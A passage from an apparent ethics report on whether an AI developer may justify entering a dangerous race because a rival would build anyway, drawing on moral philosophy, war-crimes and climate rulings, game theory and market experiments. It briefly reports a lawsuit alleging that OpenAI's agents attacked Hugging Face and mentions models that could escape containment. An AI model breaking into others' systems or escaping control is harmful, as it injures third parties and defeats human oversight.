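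Firm B's freedom to choose also gives Firm A more options. Gewirth thinks Abrams should not treat torture and the destruction of the city as the only possible outcomes. In his view, someone should negotiate with the terrorists, listen to their grievances and search for the bomb. He calls a person who reasons this way a concrete absolutist, whereas an abstract absolutist ignores consequences. The notes from Pomona College suggest that if all these efforts failed, the concrete absolutist would still tell Abrams to refuse. Someone who doesn't go that far can still think Firm A should try to change Firm B's mind, since Firm B, unlike a trolley, can be reasoned with.

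### Acting on an offer and acting alone

Frances Kamm takes a middle view, which McMahan explains and rejects. She thinks it matters that the captain made Jim an offer. In her contrasting case, Scan, Jim watches from a distance and learns from an infallible brain scanner that the captain will release nineteen hostages if someone else kills one, but the captain hasn't asked anyone to do it.

Kamm thinks that when the captain makes the offer, Jim acts as his substitute, and all responsibility for the death passes to the captain. In Scan, Jim acts on his own initiative and keeps some of the responsibility. She therefore thinks that killing the hostage is "more permissible" after an offer, if it is permissible in Scan at all, and that collaborating with an evil man can sometimes be better than acting alone.

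Firm A is in the position of Jim in Scan. Nobody is coercing it, and Firm B hasn't offered to stop if Firm A builds. Firm A's leaders have studied Firm B's plans from outside and decided for themselves how to respond. Their reading of those plans is also far from infallible, and Firm B still has a 40% chance of finishing first if Firm A enters. On Kamm's view, then, Firm A can't pass all responsibility for its own system to Firm B.

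A government could ask Firm A to build, perhaps to stay ahead of a rival state. Firm A would be acting on the government's behalf, but the government wouldn't be in the captain's position, because it isn't the one threatening to do something worse. It would be more like the landlord in another of Kamm's examples, who tells his lawyer to evict a poor tenant. Kamm thinks responsibility passes from the lawyer to the landlord if it is permissible for the lawyer to act for him. McMahan replies that the lawyer still acts wrongly, although his professional role may excuse him, and that the lawyer could resign. An engineer at Firm A who says she only builds what her employer asks for could also resign.

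McMahan also doubts that an offer makes any difference to what Jim may do. Suppose the captain makes the offer only because he overhears Jim wondering aloud whether to shoot someone. Kamm gives no rule for deciding who is responsible in mixed cases like this. Or suppose Jim's scanner shows that he can save nineteen people by shooting one now, and that he will probably get an offer if he approaches the captain. But the captain is becoming irritable and may soon demand that Jim kill two. If an offer made killing more permissible, Jim would have some reason to risk the extra death to get the offer, which McMahan finds hard to believe.

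In his view, Jim would do the same thing for the same reason with or without an offer, and who gets the blame is not itself a reason to kill or to refrain. He suspects that people who think otherwise are often "clutching at straws of exculpation". Some participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments were reluctant to do what they believed would seriously harm someone, but continued once the experimenters told them they were not responsible.

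McMahan's view is more favorable to Firm A in one way. He thinks that if Jim were a spy who couldn't reveal himself to the captain, Jim would be required to shoot one hostage even though the captain had made him no offer, and the captain would bear all the blame. So the absence of coercion doesn't automatically defeat Firm A's case. But Jim escapes blame because saving nineteen people justifies what he does. Firm A would first have to show that its two-point reduction justifies building, and it can't use Firm B's guilt to do that.

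### Arendt on the lesser evil

Hannah Arendt, in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), was much more suspicious of people who cooperate with wrongdoing to limit it. She describes Germans who served under the Nazis and said afterwards that they had stayed in their jobs to prevent worse things. They claimed that only people inside the regime could soften what it did, and that those who withdrew from public life had cared only about their own souls. Many defendants at the postwar trials also said somebody else would have done the same work.

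Arendt objects on political grounds that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". The Nazis introduced their measures against Jews gradually, and people accepted each one because they thought refusing to cooperate would make things worse. Eventually the regime was committing mass murder, and nothing worse was left to prevent. Arendt thought totalitarian governments deliberately used the lesser-evil argument to accustom officials and the public to evil.

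She adds that most of the people who made this argument were civil servants who had not conspired against Hitler, and that the regime could not have survived without their expertise. Because no leader can achieve anything without help, she would ask people who say they merely obeyed why they gave their support. The question is useful for Firm A's safety researchers, who may make its system less dangerous but may also help the system work well enough to sell and make the company easier to trust.

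The comparison has limits, since AI developers aren't trying to murder anyone. Arendt also concedes that staying inside might have made political sense if people had overthrown Hitler, or even tried to, in the regime's early stages. A developer that enters the race to end it might fit that exception, but only if it started trying early and could point to what it had done.

Her warning about gradual acceptance applies more directly. Successive versions of Anthropic's scaling policy gave more and more weight to the behavior of rivals. Each change may have been sensible, and a company should be able to drop rules that don't work. But a developer that compares each step only with what its rivals are doing at the time could end up taking risks that its founders would have refused. The developer would be less likely to do this unknowingly if it had written down, before the pressure began, a level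 of risk it would not exceed even if every rival did.

Arendt also argues that the people who withdrew were not irresponsible. She thinks responsibility for the world requires at least some political power, and that complete powerlessness is a valid excuse. An engineer who resigns from Firm A and fails to stop the race could honestly give that excuse. The firm probably couldn't, because a company at the frontier has money, expertise and the attention of governments. If it abstains, it should still use them to make Firm B safer.

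### The guard who is 90% as brutal

In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander (not the legal philosopher Larry Alexander) mentions a more uncomfortable comparison, a Twitter poll on whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as their average coworker. He raises it while discussing whether people may support an AI company whose product has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe when a competitor's has a 90% chance.

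Firm A closely resembles this guard in one respect. If it enters the race, the total risk falls from 18% to 16%, which is about 89% of what it would have been.

Scott Alexander uses "deontological bar" for what this report calls a constraint. After trying several definitions, he suggests that we shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that following it would mean cooperating while our enemy defects. On this view, Ukraine may keep its army, even though the world would be better if every country disarmed. But a blogger shouldn't spread misinformation just because other bloggers do, since he won't necessarily lose to them if he doesn't.

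He thinks that supporting the more responsible AI companies violates no prohibition under this test. Tens of thousands of people already work for such companies, and investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars, so hardly any norm against it remains. But he admits that the same reasoning would justify taking the guard's job. He could avoid that conclusion by acting as if everyone would follow his rule, but then he would have to tell Ukraine to disarm.

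The test seems to fail because it takes account of what rivals are doing but leaves out the victims. Ukraine's army fights the soldiers who invaded, whereas a camp guard beats prisoners who haven't defected against anyone, and they still have a claim not to be beaten even if other guards beat them too. Most of the people Firm A endangers haven't defected against anyone either. So the argument for keeping an army doesn't apply to Firm A, which needs a justification that it could give to the people at risk.

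It may still have a better one than the guard, mainly because of what each of them intends. The guard has to hurt prisoners deliberately, since brutality is part of the job, and he chooses every blow even if he strikes fewer than his coworkers. Firm A would be happiest if its system never harmed anyone. (Whether a constraint applies to developers who sincerely think their system is safe is a separate question.)

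This difference matters for the reply that Firm A endangers the same people it protects. The guard can say something similar, because each prisoner would presumably prefer him to a crueler replacement. If that were enough, he could permissibly take the job. People who think he still mustn't take it can say that deliberately beating an innocent person is wrong even if someone else would beat him harder. They don't have to say the same about imposing a risk when doing so lowers everyone's chance of dying. So the guard's case doesn't refute Firm A's best argument, but it shows that being better than one's replacement isn't always enough, even from the victim's point of view.

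The two cases also differ in certainty. The guard is sure to hurt people, whereas there is an 84% chance that nobody dies if Firm A enters the race, which makes Firm A's act less serious than his. But the guard knows that the camp exists and how his coworkers treat the prisoners, so he can be fairly sure that he would spare them some harm. Firm A is guessing about a system that nobody has built and decisions that Firm B hasn't made. Scott Alexander explains the ban on assassinating elected leaders partly by the fact that far more people think they can foresee an assassination's good results than really can. Firm A's leaders should have the same doubt about their two percentage points.

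The guard might be a hero if he had taken the job to smuggle prisoners out and was brutal only when he would otherwise have been caught, although some deontologists would still object to the beatings. Firm A's leaders could try to be like him by using their place in the race to get binding limits on every developer, and by imposing no more risk than this requires. But a guard who could safely be half as brutal as his coworkers can't defend being 90% as brutal by pointing out that they are worse.

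## How courts have ruled on the same plea

Judges have heard real defendants argue, like the hypothetical camp guard, that the harm would have happened without them. Some made the no-difference claim, while others said they had prevented something worse. A ruling can't settle whether an act was morally wrong, because judges must also consider deterrence, evidence and what an order would achieve. But these judges tested the plea against actual facts, and several of their reasons apply outside a courtroom.

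### The soldier at Branjevo farm

On July 16, 1995, a soldier named Dražen Erdemović joined a firing squad at Branjevo farm in Bosnia and killed about 70 unarmed Muslim civilians. He said that his commander had threatened to kill him if he refused, and that the other soldiers would have shot the victims anyway. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) sentenced him to ten years in prison.

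In October 1997, the appeal judges sent the case back because Erdemović had not understood what he was pleading guilty to, according to the ICTY press release *Erdemovic case* (1997). They also decided, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defense for a soldier charged with a war crime or a crime against humanity that involves killing innocent people.

Judges Gabrielle McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah explained their reasons in a joint opinion that the ICTY (1997) released with the judgment. They considered the Italian case of a man named Masetti, who had organized the execution of two partisans on his battalion commander's orders. The Italian court acquitted him because the partisans would have died even if he and his men had given up their lives.

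McDonald and Vohrah rejected this reasoning as utilitarian. In their view, the rule against killing innocent people doesn't depend on weighing harms, so it holds even when the victims are doomed. They also thought an exception for doomed victims would be arbitrary. Under such an exception, a man who shot a doomed prisoner to save himself would go free, but a man who shot a stranger to save his own child would be guilty if the stranger would otherwise have lived, even though it is equally unrealistic to expect either man to refuse.

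They also argued, more practically, that soldiers often face such threats in wartime and that criminals shouldn't be able to give their agents impunity by threatening them. They added that judges could take duress into account by reducing the sentence, if necessary to no punishment.

The presiding judge, Antonio Cassese, dissented. *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997) sets four conditions for allowing the defense. The threat must be to life or limb, the defendant must have no adequate way to escape it, his response must be proportionate to it, and he must not have brought the situation on himself. Cassese doubted that anyone could meet the third condition by killing someone to save his own life. But he thought a defendant might meet it if the victims would very probably have died whatever he did, because refusing would only have added his death to theirs.

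Cassese imagined a van driver who unknowingly takes prisoners to their execution. To keep him quiet, the executioners tell him to shoot one of the prisoners or be shot himself. Cassese thought it might be too much to expect the driver to die when his death would save no one. He also didn't think a light sentence would solve the problem, since a conviction would still mean that the driver should have acted differently.

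This is the most sympathetic treatment of the plea in the case, but it gives Firm A little support. Cassese gave weight to the victims' certain death because Erdemović would have been killed if he had refused to shoot them. Firm A's leaders face no such threat if they abstain, and Cassese didn't suggest that a person may volunteer for a firing squad whenever it has enough men without him.

For Cassese, a threat to the defendant's life was not enough to establish duress. He wanted the trial judges to consider whether Erdemović really had no other way to escape the threat. In some cases, he wrote, judges might find that a defendant had not done all he could to save the victims, or that it was too speculative to say they would have died anyway. Erdemović could not plead duress at all if he had joined his unit when he knew or should have known that it intended to commit such crimes, or if he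 had stayed after finding out.

Erdemović then pleaded guilty to a war crime, which McDonald and Vohrah considered the less serious charge, and new trial judges sentenced him to five years in 1998. According to International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, the trial judges accepted that he had faced a real risk of being killed if he disobeyed, and they gave weight to his personal circumstances, admission of guilt, remorse and cooperation with prosecutors. The mitigating factors listed there do not include the argument that someone else would have shot the same people.

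### Staying in the job to prevent worse

Ernst von Weizsäcker's plea was closer to a lesser-evil justification. He was the top civil servant in the German Foreign Office from 1938 to 1943, and like many of the officials Arendt later criticized, he said he had stayed in his post to prevent worse. He claimed to have worked for peace and helped Hitler's opponents. An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other senior officials in *United States v Weizsaecker* (1949), known as the Ministries trial. The judges believed much of his story and acquitted him of most of the charges concerning aggressive war.

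But the judges convicted von Weizsäcker over the deportation of Jews from France. In March 1942, the SS asked whether the Foreign Office objected to sending about 6,000 Jews to Auschwitz, and he approved the reply that it had no objection. The judges held that nobody may consent to an imminent murder because he hopes it will eventually help him get rid of the chief murderer. They sentenced him to seven years in prison, then cut the sentence to five after setting aside his one conviction for crimes against peace.

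A company that develops frontier AI to make the industry safer should take this reasoning seriously. Its systems impose risks once it builds and releases them, while the benefits depend on what rivals and legislators do later. The comparison isn't exact, since the harm from the company's systems is also uncertain and the company isn't approving anyone's murder. But the judges refused to let von Weizsäcker's good intentions excuse a particular crime, even though they didn't treat those intentions as worthless.

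German judges considered an even closer case. The Nazis killed tens of thousands of psychiatric patients and needed asylum doctors to help decide which ones to kill. Some doctors who opposed the killings stayed in their jobs and put certain patients on the lists so that they could keep others off. They said that if they had refused, more willing doctors would have taken their places and saved nobody.

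The Supreme Court for the British Zone of occupied Germany ruled in 1949 that the doctors in such cases had acted unlawfully, because nobody may weigh innocent lives against one another by counting them. But it held that a doctor who had taken part only to save as many patients as he could might escape punishment, given the terrible conflict he was in.

Suppose a doctor stayed at an asylum and sent 75 of its 100 patients to be killed, when a replacement would have sent all 100. The 75 would have died anyway. Before he chose any names, by staying he had reduced each patient's chance of death from 100% to 75%, a far greater improvement than Firm A's two percentage points. He could therefore make Firm A's best argument, that he had acted in every patient's interest, but on the court's reasoning he would still have acted unlawfully.

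Firm A can reply that it singles out nobody and hopes everyone will live, whereas the doctor picked out particular people and helped send them to certain death. Because of this difference, a deontologist could accept the ruling and still permit Firm A to lower everyone's risk. But the judges were lenient only toward doctors who had taken part purely to save people, and Firm A also expects to make money.

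### Market substitution

Fossil fuel companies have made a version of the no-difference claim called market substitution. They argue that if one company leaves its coal or oil in the ground, customers will buy the same amount from another, with no benefit to the climate.

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a mining company wanted to dig an open-cut coal mine near the town of Gloucester in New South Wales. It argued that steelmakers would use coal from somewhere else if the state refused permission. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, refused permission anyway, in large part because of the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community. Its effect on the climate was a further reason.

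Preston rejected the market substitution argument for two reasons. First, the company had not proved that another mine would replace this one, and other governments might refuse permission too. Second, he thought the argument was illogical, because a mine's unacceptable damage doesn't become acceptable just because another mine, which may never exist, might do the same.

A company with better evidence could overcome the first answer but not the second, which resembles the deontologist's reply to the no-difference claim. The second answer is more convincing about the landscape than about the climate. Digging up a different valley would spare this one, but a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever the coal came from. If other mines replaced all of the coal, refusing this mine would not help the climate, and Preston would need to explain why its emissions should still count against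 it. He could say that every planning authority is responsible for the projects it approves, just as every developer is responsible for what it builds.

Dutch courts have answered Shell's replacement defense in two different ways. HFW's *Milieudefensie v Shell* recounts that the environmental group Milieudefensie and others sued the company in April 2019. In 2021 the Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030, and to do its best to achieve the same cut in emissions from the fuel its customers burn. Shell objected that its competitors would take its place. The court replied that this remained to be seen, and that Shell would have to do its part even if it was true.

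The Hague Court of Appeal annulled this order in November 2024. The judges still found that human rights and an unwritten standard of care oblige Shell to reduce its emissions, as Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* explains, but they refused to impose a particular percentage. Shell's targets for its own emissions were already in line with Milieudefensie's demands. For its customers' emissions, the judges found no agreed standard for how much the oil and gas industry should cut, according to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024).

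The judges also thought that an order about customers' emissions would achieve nothing, because Shell could obey it by no longer reselling fuel that it buys from other producers. "Other companies would then take over that trade," they concluded, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell*.

Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, has argued more broadly that a court ruling "would not reduce overall customer demand" for petrol, diesel and gas (Insurance Journal, 2026). The judges' reasoning was about resale, where Shell is a middleman and its suppliers can find another buyer. It doesn't follow that if Shell left oil in the ground, someone else would pump the same amount. The judges also suggested that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty.

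The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on May 22, 2026. Shell still says that a binding target would be ineffective and counterproductive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, so the 2024 ruling may not be final.

Milieudefensie has sued Shell again, this time over its plans to produce more natural gas (NL Times, *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production*, 2026). The reasoning about resale would help Shell much less here. If a judge told it not to open new gas fields, it could not comply by giving up its trade in other companies' fuel.

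### When replacement matters to a judge

Judges gave the replacement argument the least weight when deciding whether the defendant had done wrong. McDonald and Vohrah were willing to suppose that Erdemović's victims would have died anyway, and the Hague District Court was willing to suppose that competitors would replace Shell. They still held Erdemović and Shell to their own duties. The judges in the British zone did the same even for doctors who had saved lives.

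The plea counted for most when judges were deciding what to order. An order is meant to change what happens, so it is reasonable to refuse one that would only move Shell's trade to its competitors. But a company can't treat that refusal as permission. The appeal judges thought Shell had a duty to cut its emissions, even though they would not order a specific percentage cut. Firm A's leaders are choosing how to act, so they are in Shell's position, not the judges'. A judge would have a reason not to issue a futile order, but Firm A's leaders would still need a reason to build.

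Punishment depended more on the defendant's motives and the pressure he was under. These factors might lead people to blame an engineer less if she would lose her visa by resigning from Firm A. They would help the firm much less, because commercial pressure is hardly comparable to a commander's threat to shoot.

Judges wanted proof when a defendant argued that replacement made the harm acceptable. Preston asked the mining company for it, and Cassese would have asked Erdemović. The appeal judges in The Hague accepted the argument more readily, probably because it is easy to see how another trader could buy and resell the same fuel. Similarly, if an AI company only resells access to another developer's model, its customers can quickly go elsewhere, so stopping it would achieve little.

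A frontier developer is harder to replace than a reseller, but there is still good evidence that others would carry on if one American company abstained. Firm A could probably satisfy a judge like Preston on that point. To justify building as the lesser evil, though, it would also have to prove that Firm B would be far more dangerous, and the public evidence for that is weak. If the company that wants to impose a risk has to prove its case, as the mining company had to, then uncertainty about Firm B counts against building.

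The fossil fuel cases also don't address Firm A's claim that Firm B's system would be worse. Shell argued that its competitors' fuel would do the same damage, so rejecting that argument doesn't refute Firm A's. Von Weizsäcker and the doctors did claim to be preventing something worse, but they had taken part in deliberate killing. None of these cases involved a defendant who imposed a risk on people to reduce the total risk to those same people, so none settles whether Firm A's best argument works.

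### The suits against AI companies

A California judge may have to consider the plea in a case about AI. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, such as computer systems.

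Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- using AI systems to build ever more capable versions of themselves
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

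No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and no judge had ruled.

The plaintiffs anticipate the replacement defense, writing that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable" (quoted in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). This is roughly Preston's second answer, and it would apply even if each company could prove that another would replace it.

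They also use the companies' own warnings as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors, given that week, that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Opponents can accept the companies' admission of danger, on which the replacement defense depends, and still reject the defense.

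The defense does not obviously apply to harm that a company has already done. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. To use the replacement defense, OpenAI would have to argue that another company's agents would otherwise have broken into Hugging Face that week, which would be hard to support.

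Companies that try to slow down together face a different legal risk, an antitrust suit. In September, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they say reduced the value of subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So a developer who fears such a suit can still campaign for binding rules.

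The number of defendants could matter if a judge in the November case has to decide whether an order would be futile. In a separate case, Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI alone from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". If a judge stopped only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could carry on, much as other traders could take over Shell's resale business. The nonprofits in the November case have sued all three American companies at the frontier, along with Meta and SpaceX. Anyone arguing that an order against all five would be futile would have to show that developers outside the case, most of them probably in China, would soon build the same systems without American models to copy.

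## When every developer gives the same defense

All five companies that the nonprofits sued in November could offer the replacement defense, each citing the other four as its reason for not stopping. The same thing happens in Firm A's case if Firm B's leaders don't consider themselves the careless ones. Each firm then builds because it expects the other to build anyway. Each is right about the other, but partly because the other has accepted the same argument.

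Two developers can each justify building by predicting that the other will build anyway, and both predictions can be true. Similarly, two men who each refuse to put down a gun until the other does are both facing a gun. But neither man can talk about the other's gun as if he had nothing to do with it, and the five companies can't defend themselves as a group by pointing at one another.

In TIME in 2023, Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers about the technology's risks, illustrated this reasoning with a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that although the ice may break if he sprints, Bob might sprint, and he can probably do it more carefully than Bob. Bob may be thinking the same about him.

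Grace objects to calling AI an arms race mainly because a country can win an arms race, whereas the AI itself may win this one. Rushing could then be the wrong choice, depending on several factors she lists, including how much safety people gain by going slower, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up.

### Two games

In July 2026, Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks losing. That description also fits an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and refuses only for fear that the other won't.

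Firm A could be in either game, depending on what its leaders want. The table below uses their own estimates from the original example, with two assumptions: the 10% chance that Firm B never builds the system is the chance that Firm B tries and fails, and Firm A would have the same chance of failing if it built alone. Lower numbers are better for Firm A.

| What the firms do | Risk that everyone dies | Risk minus the value of winning to Firm A |
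|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| Only Firm A builds | 9 | −3 |
| Both build | 16 | 8 |
| Only Firm B builds | 18 | 18 |

If Firm A's leaders care only about the risk, they are in an assurance game. They should build if Firm B builds, since building lowers the risk from 18% to 16%. But they should stop if Firm B stops, since stopping lowers the risk from 9% to zero.

In the last column, Firm A's leaders also want the money and glory of winning. Suppose that attraction is worth as much to them as a 12-point cut in the risk if Firm A builds alone, but only eight points if both firms build, because Firm A is then less likely to finish first. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which Firm A now does better by building whether Firm B builds (8 against 18) or stops (−3 against 0), although its leaders would still rather have both firms stop than both build.

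Only leaders in the assurance game can honestly use the replacement defense. In the prisoner's dilemma, Firm A's leaders would go on building even if Firm B stopped. A chief executive who says her company is in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore admitting, perhaps without realizing it, that Firm B is not her reason for building. She could reply that only Firm B's leaders have such preferences. Her defense would then survive, because Firm B would build whether or not Firm A did. But she would need to know what Firm B's leaders want, and she can't infer that from the fact that they are building, since they would build in either game as long as Firm A does.

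Firm A's leaders also don't need to be sure that Firm B would stop. They add two percentage points of risk if they stop and Firm B builds, but nine if they build when Firm B would have stopped. By their own figures, stopping is safer if the chance that Firm B would also stop is more than two in eleven, or about 18%. This assumes that each firm decides without seeing the other's choice and can't change its mind. If Firm A could start again after seeing Firm B carry on, it would lose less by stopping, so a smaller chance might be enough.

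In the summer and fall of 2026, the leading companies talked like players in an assurance game. Anthropic said in June that it expected to pause if other developers verifiably did. In July, Axios reported that Altman had talked to White House officials about slowing down, and that he thought pacing AI as models improve was "in everyone's interest". OpenAI had also helped shape the wording of the employees' letter about pacing. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of rival companies backed him.

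But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same things. It too would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but it would gain most if its rivals slowed down and it didn't. The two games differ in whether a company would stop once the others had, and no company has yet been in that position. Anthropic's six-week delay is somewhat better evidence than a speech, because the company gave something up. But Axios estimated that about 40% of the stock market was tied to AI, so investors would have a lot to lose if a company kept its word.

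So the assurance game fits what the leaders said they wanted in the fall of 2026, and anyone who uses the replacement defense is committed to accepting it. The prisoner's dilemma may fit the companies' financial incentives better. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer a slowdown with inspections and penalties to one based on promises, because penalties can also restrain a company that would like to cheat. The evidence about China is weaker, because Bessent's remark that the Chinese wouldn't pause could be true in either game while American companies are still racing.

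### When everyone is the most careful

Firm B's leaders may have a table of their own, identical except that the firms' names are switched. They think their own system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and Firm A's has a 20% chance. The tables can't both be right. If Firm A's table is correct, the risk was 9% with Firm A building alone, and Firm B raised it to 16% by joining in. If Firm B's table is correct, Firm A raised the risk by the same amount by joining Firm B. Each firm believes it is lowering the risk by two percentage points, but at least one is raising it by seven.

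Both firms could also be wrong. Suppose they are equally careful, and each firm's system would have a 15% chance of killing everyone if that firm built alone and a 20% chance in a race. The total risk is then 13.5% if one firm builds and 20% if both do. A firm that cares only about the risk should stop regardless of what the other does. These firms are in what Grace calls "the exact opposite of a race", where it is best for each to go slowly. They race anyway because each believes it is more careful than the other.

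If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. Someone who knows only that a company believes this should give it, on average, at most a one-in-five chance of being right, however sincere the company is. To support its claim, the company needs evidence from outsiders. Anthropic has some, since it ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's grades, but the defense also depends on how much more careful the company is than its rivals and how much it speeds them up.

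Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, tries in *Principles for the AGI Race* to find rules for people whose judgment may have gone wrong in this way. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad because you think it is better for the world that you win than that someone else does, which is very close to the replacement defense. He distrusts racers who simply choose whatever they expect to have the best results, because their picture of the world may be mistaken or their thinking corrupt. He would have them ask instead what rules would be good for anyone in a similar situation to follow, including people who are wrong.

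One of his rules is that nobody should make such a decision without involving people who have no conflict of interest. He is thinking of conflicts involving vast amounts of money or power, but he adds that anyone who has worked for years to make something safe will also find it hard to think critically about its dangers. This is a problem for Firm A, because its safety researchers may be the people its leaders trust most to check the estimates.

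Saunders began thinking about these rules when OpenAI was drafting its policy on dangerous capabilities. The draft didn't say whether the company would release a system in the most dangerous category, and a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders took this to mean that OpenAI might release a system that endangered the world if it thought that was right. He and several colleagues objected, and the company committed not to release such systems unless it could first reduce the risk. But the chief executive still had the main say over whether a system had become safe enough.

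Another rule requires a wide margin for error. Saunders thinks that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms can't justify imposing a serious risk on others, but that benefits ten times as large might, if the people calculating them are confident that they haven't made a tenfold mistake. Firm A prevents 1.25 points of risk for each point it imposes. Saunders is cautious partly because he fears the harms of acting more than those of not acting when a failure would be permanent. That reason is weak here, because extinction would be just as permanent if Firm B caused it. The better reason is that five companies can easily make errors of much more than 25% in their own favor.

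He also warns developers not to race their "own shadow", meaning that they should check whether the rival is really close. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project and left once it was clear that Hitler would not get an atomic bomb. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into the weapon, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

### Experiments on replacement

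Economists have tested whether people become more willing to cause harm when someone else would otherwise cause it. Much of this work responds to a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, who gave people a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. When people decided alone, 46% took the money. When a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, knowing that the mouse would die if they reached a deal, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

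*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) points out that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had bargained ten times. In its own version of the experiment, with 666 participants, anyone who took money canceled a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many participants were willing to do this for ten francs or less. For those who had ten rounds, it counts anyone who was willing at least once.

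| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition made a large difference, but the market made no significant difference once the number of rounds was the same. About 40% of those who decided alone ten times named the same price every time, and they were no more selfish than people who chose once. Of the others, nearly 90% accepted ten francs or less in at least one round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have felt a good choice in one round entitled them to a worse one in another. Developers might do the same, because they face the decision again with every new model.

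But neither experiment tested replacement. If a trader refused to bargain, the mouse lived or the patient got the surgery, so nobody could say that someone else would have done the same harm.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman changed this in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. They put five buyers and five sellers in each market, and every trade canceled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. A hundred people took part in each of three versions. In the first, each person could trade once. In the second, each person could trade up to three times, and three times as many trades were available. In both, refusing to trade reduced the number of trades that could take place. In the third, anyone could make all 15 trades, so another person could take any trade that someone refused.

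In the two versions of the experiment where traders couldn't be sure of being replaced, they made 75.5% and 78.3% of the trades that completely selfish people would have made. In the third version, where anyone could replace them, they made 99%. The last few trades gave the buyer and seller only €0.20 to split, but 83% of people in the third version tried to make them. When the same people decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation to receive €0.20.

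The researchers found that this result didn't depend on a few ruthless traders. When they formed markets only of people who were moderately concerned about the donations, and told the traders this, the traders still made 99.8% of the possible trades. In a later experiment, they told some traders about an earlier market in which many people had kept trading and others about one in which nobody had. Those who heard about the second market expected about 3.7 fewer of the others to trade. Among people who had to move first, those who heard about the second market were also 26 percentage points less likely to trade.

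Ziegler and colleagues describe this as a self-fulfilling cycle. If traders expect each other to be selfish, they will act selfishly even if they care about the donations. After trading in the larger markets, people underestimated how much their peers cared about the donations. They had accurately predicted how many others would trade but misjudged why. Firm A's leaders could make the same mistake about Firm B. They might correctly predict that Firm B will build, wrongly conclude that its leaders don't care about the danger, and so never find out that Firm B would have stopped if Firm A had.

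The researchers also conclude that regulators achieve little by removing the worst trader if others can take over, so they doubt that dissolving Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, will end the opioid crisis. They think limiting how much each trader can do is more promising, because people behaved much better when their own restraint made a difference.

These results are a poor guide to how often an AI company would give in to the same reasoning. The traders were mostly students, they had 14 seconds for each decision, and the harm fell on children they would never meet. Firm A's leaders have years to think and would die in the catastrophe themselves. They also stand to gain billions rather than a few cents, so it's hard to say whether higher stakes would make people more careful or less. The experiments do show that a group can act as if none of its members care about the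 harm, even when most of them do.

The experiments can't show whether the traders acted wrongly, although the traders themselves, on average, rated canceling a donation for money as somewhat inappropriate, about equally so in all three versions. The experiments also tested only the no-difference claim. Every trade canceled the same donation whoever made it, so no trader could claim to be keeping out someone who would do more damage.

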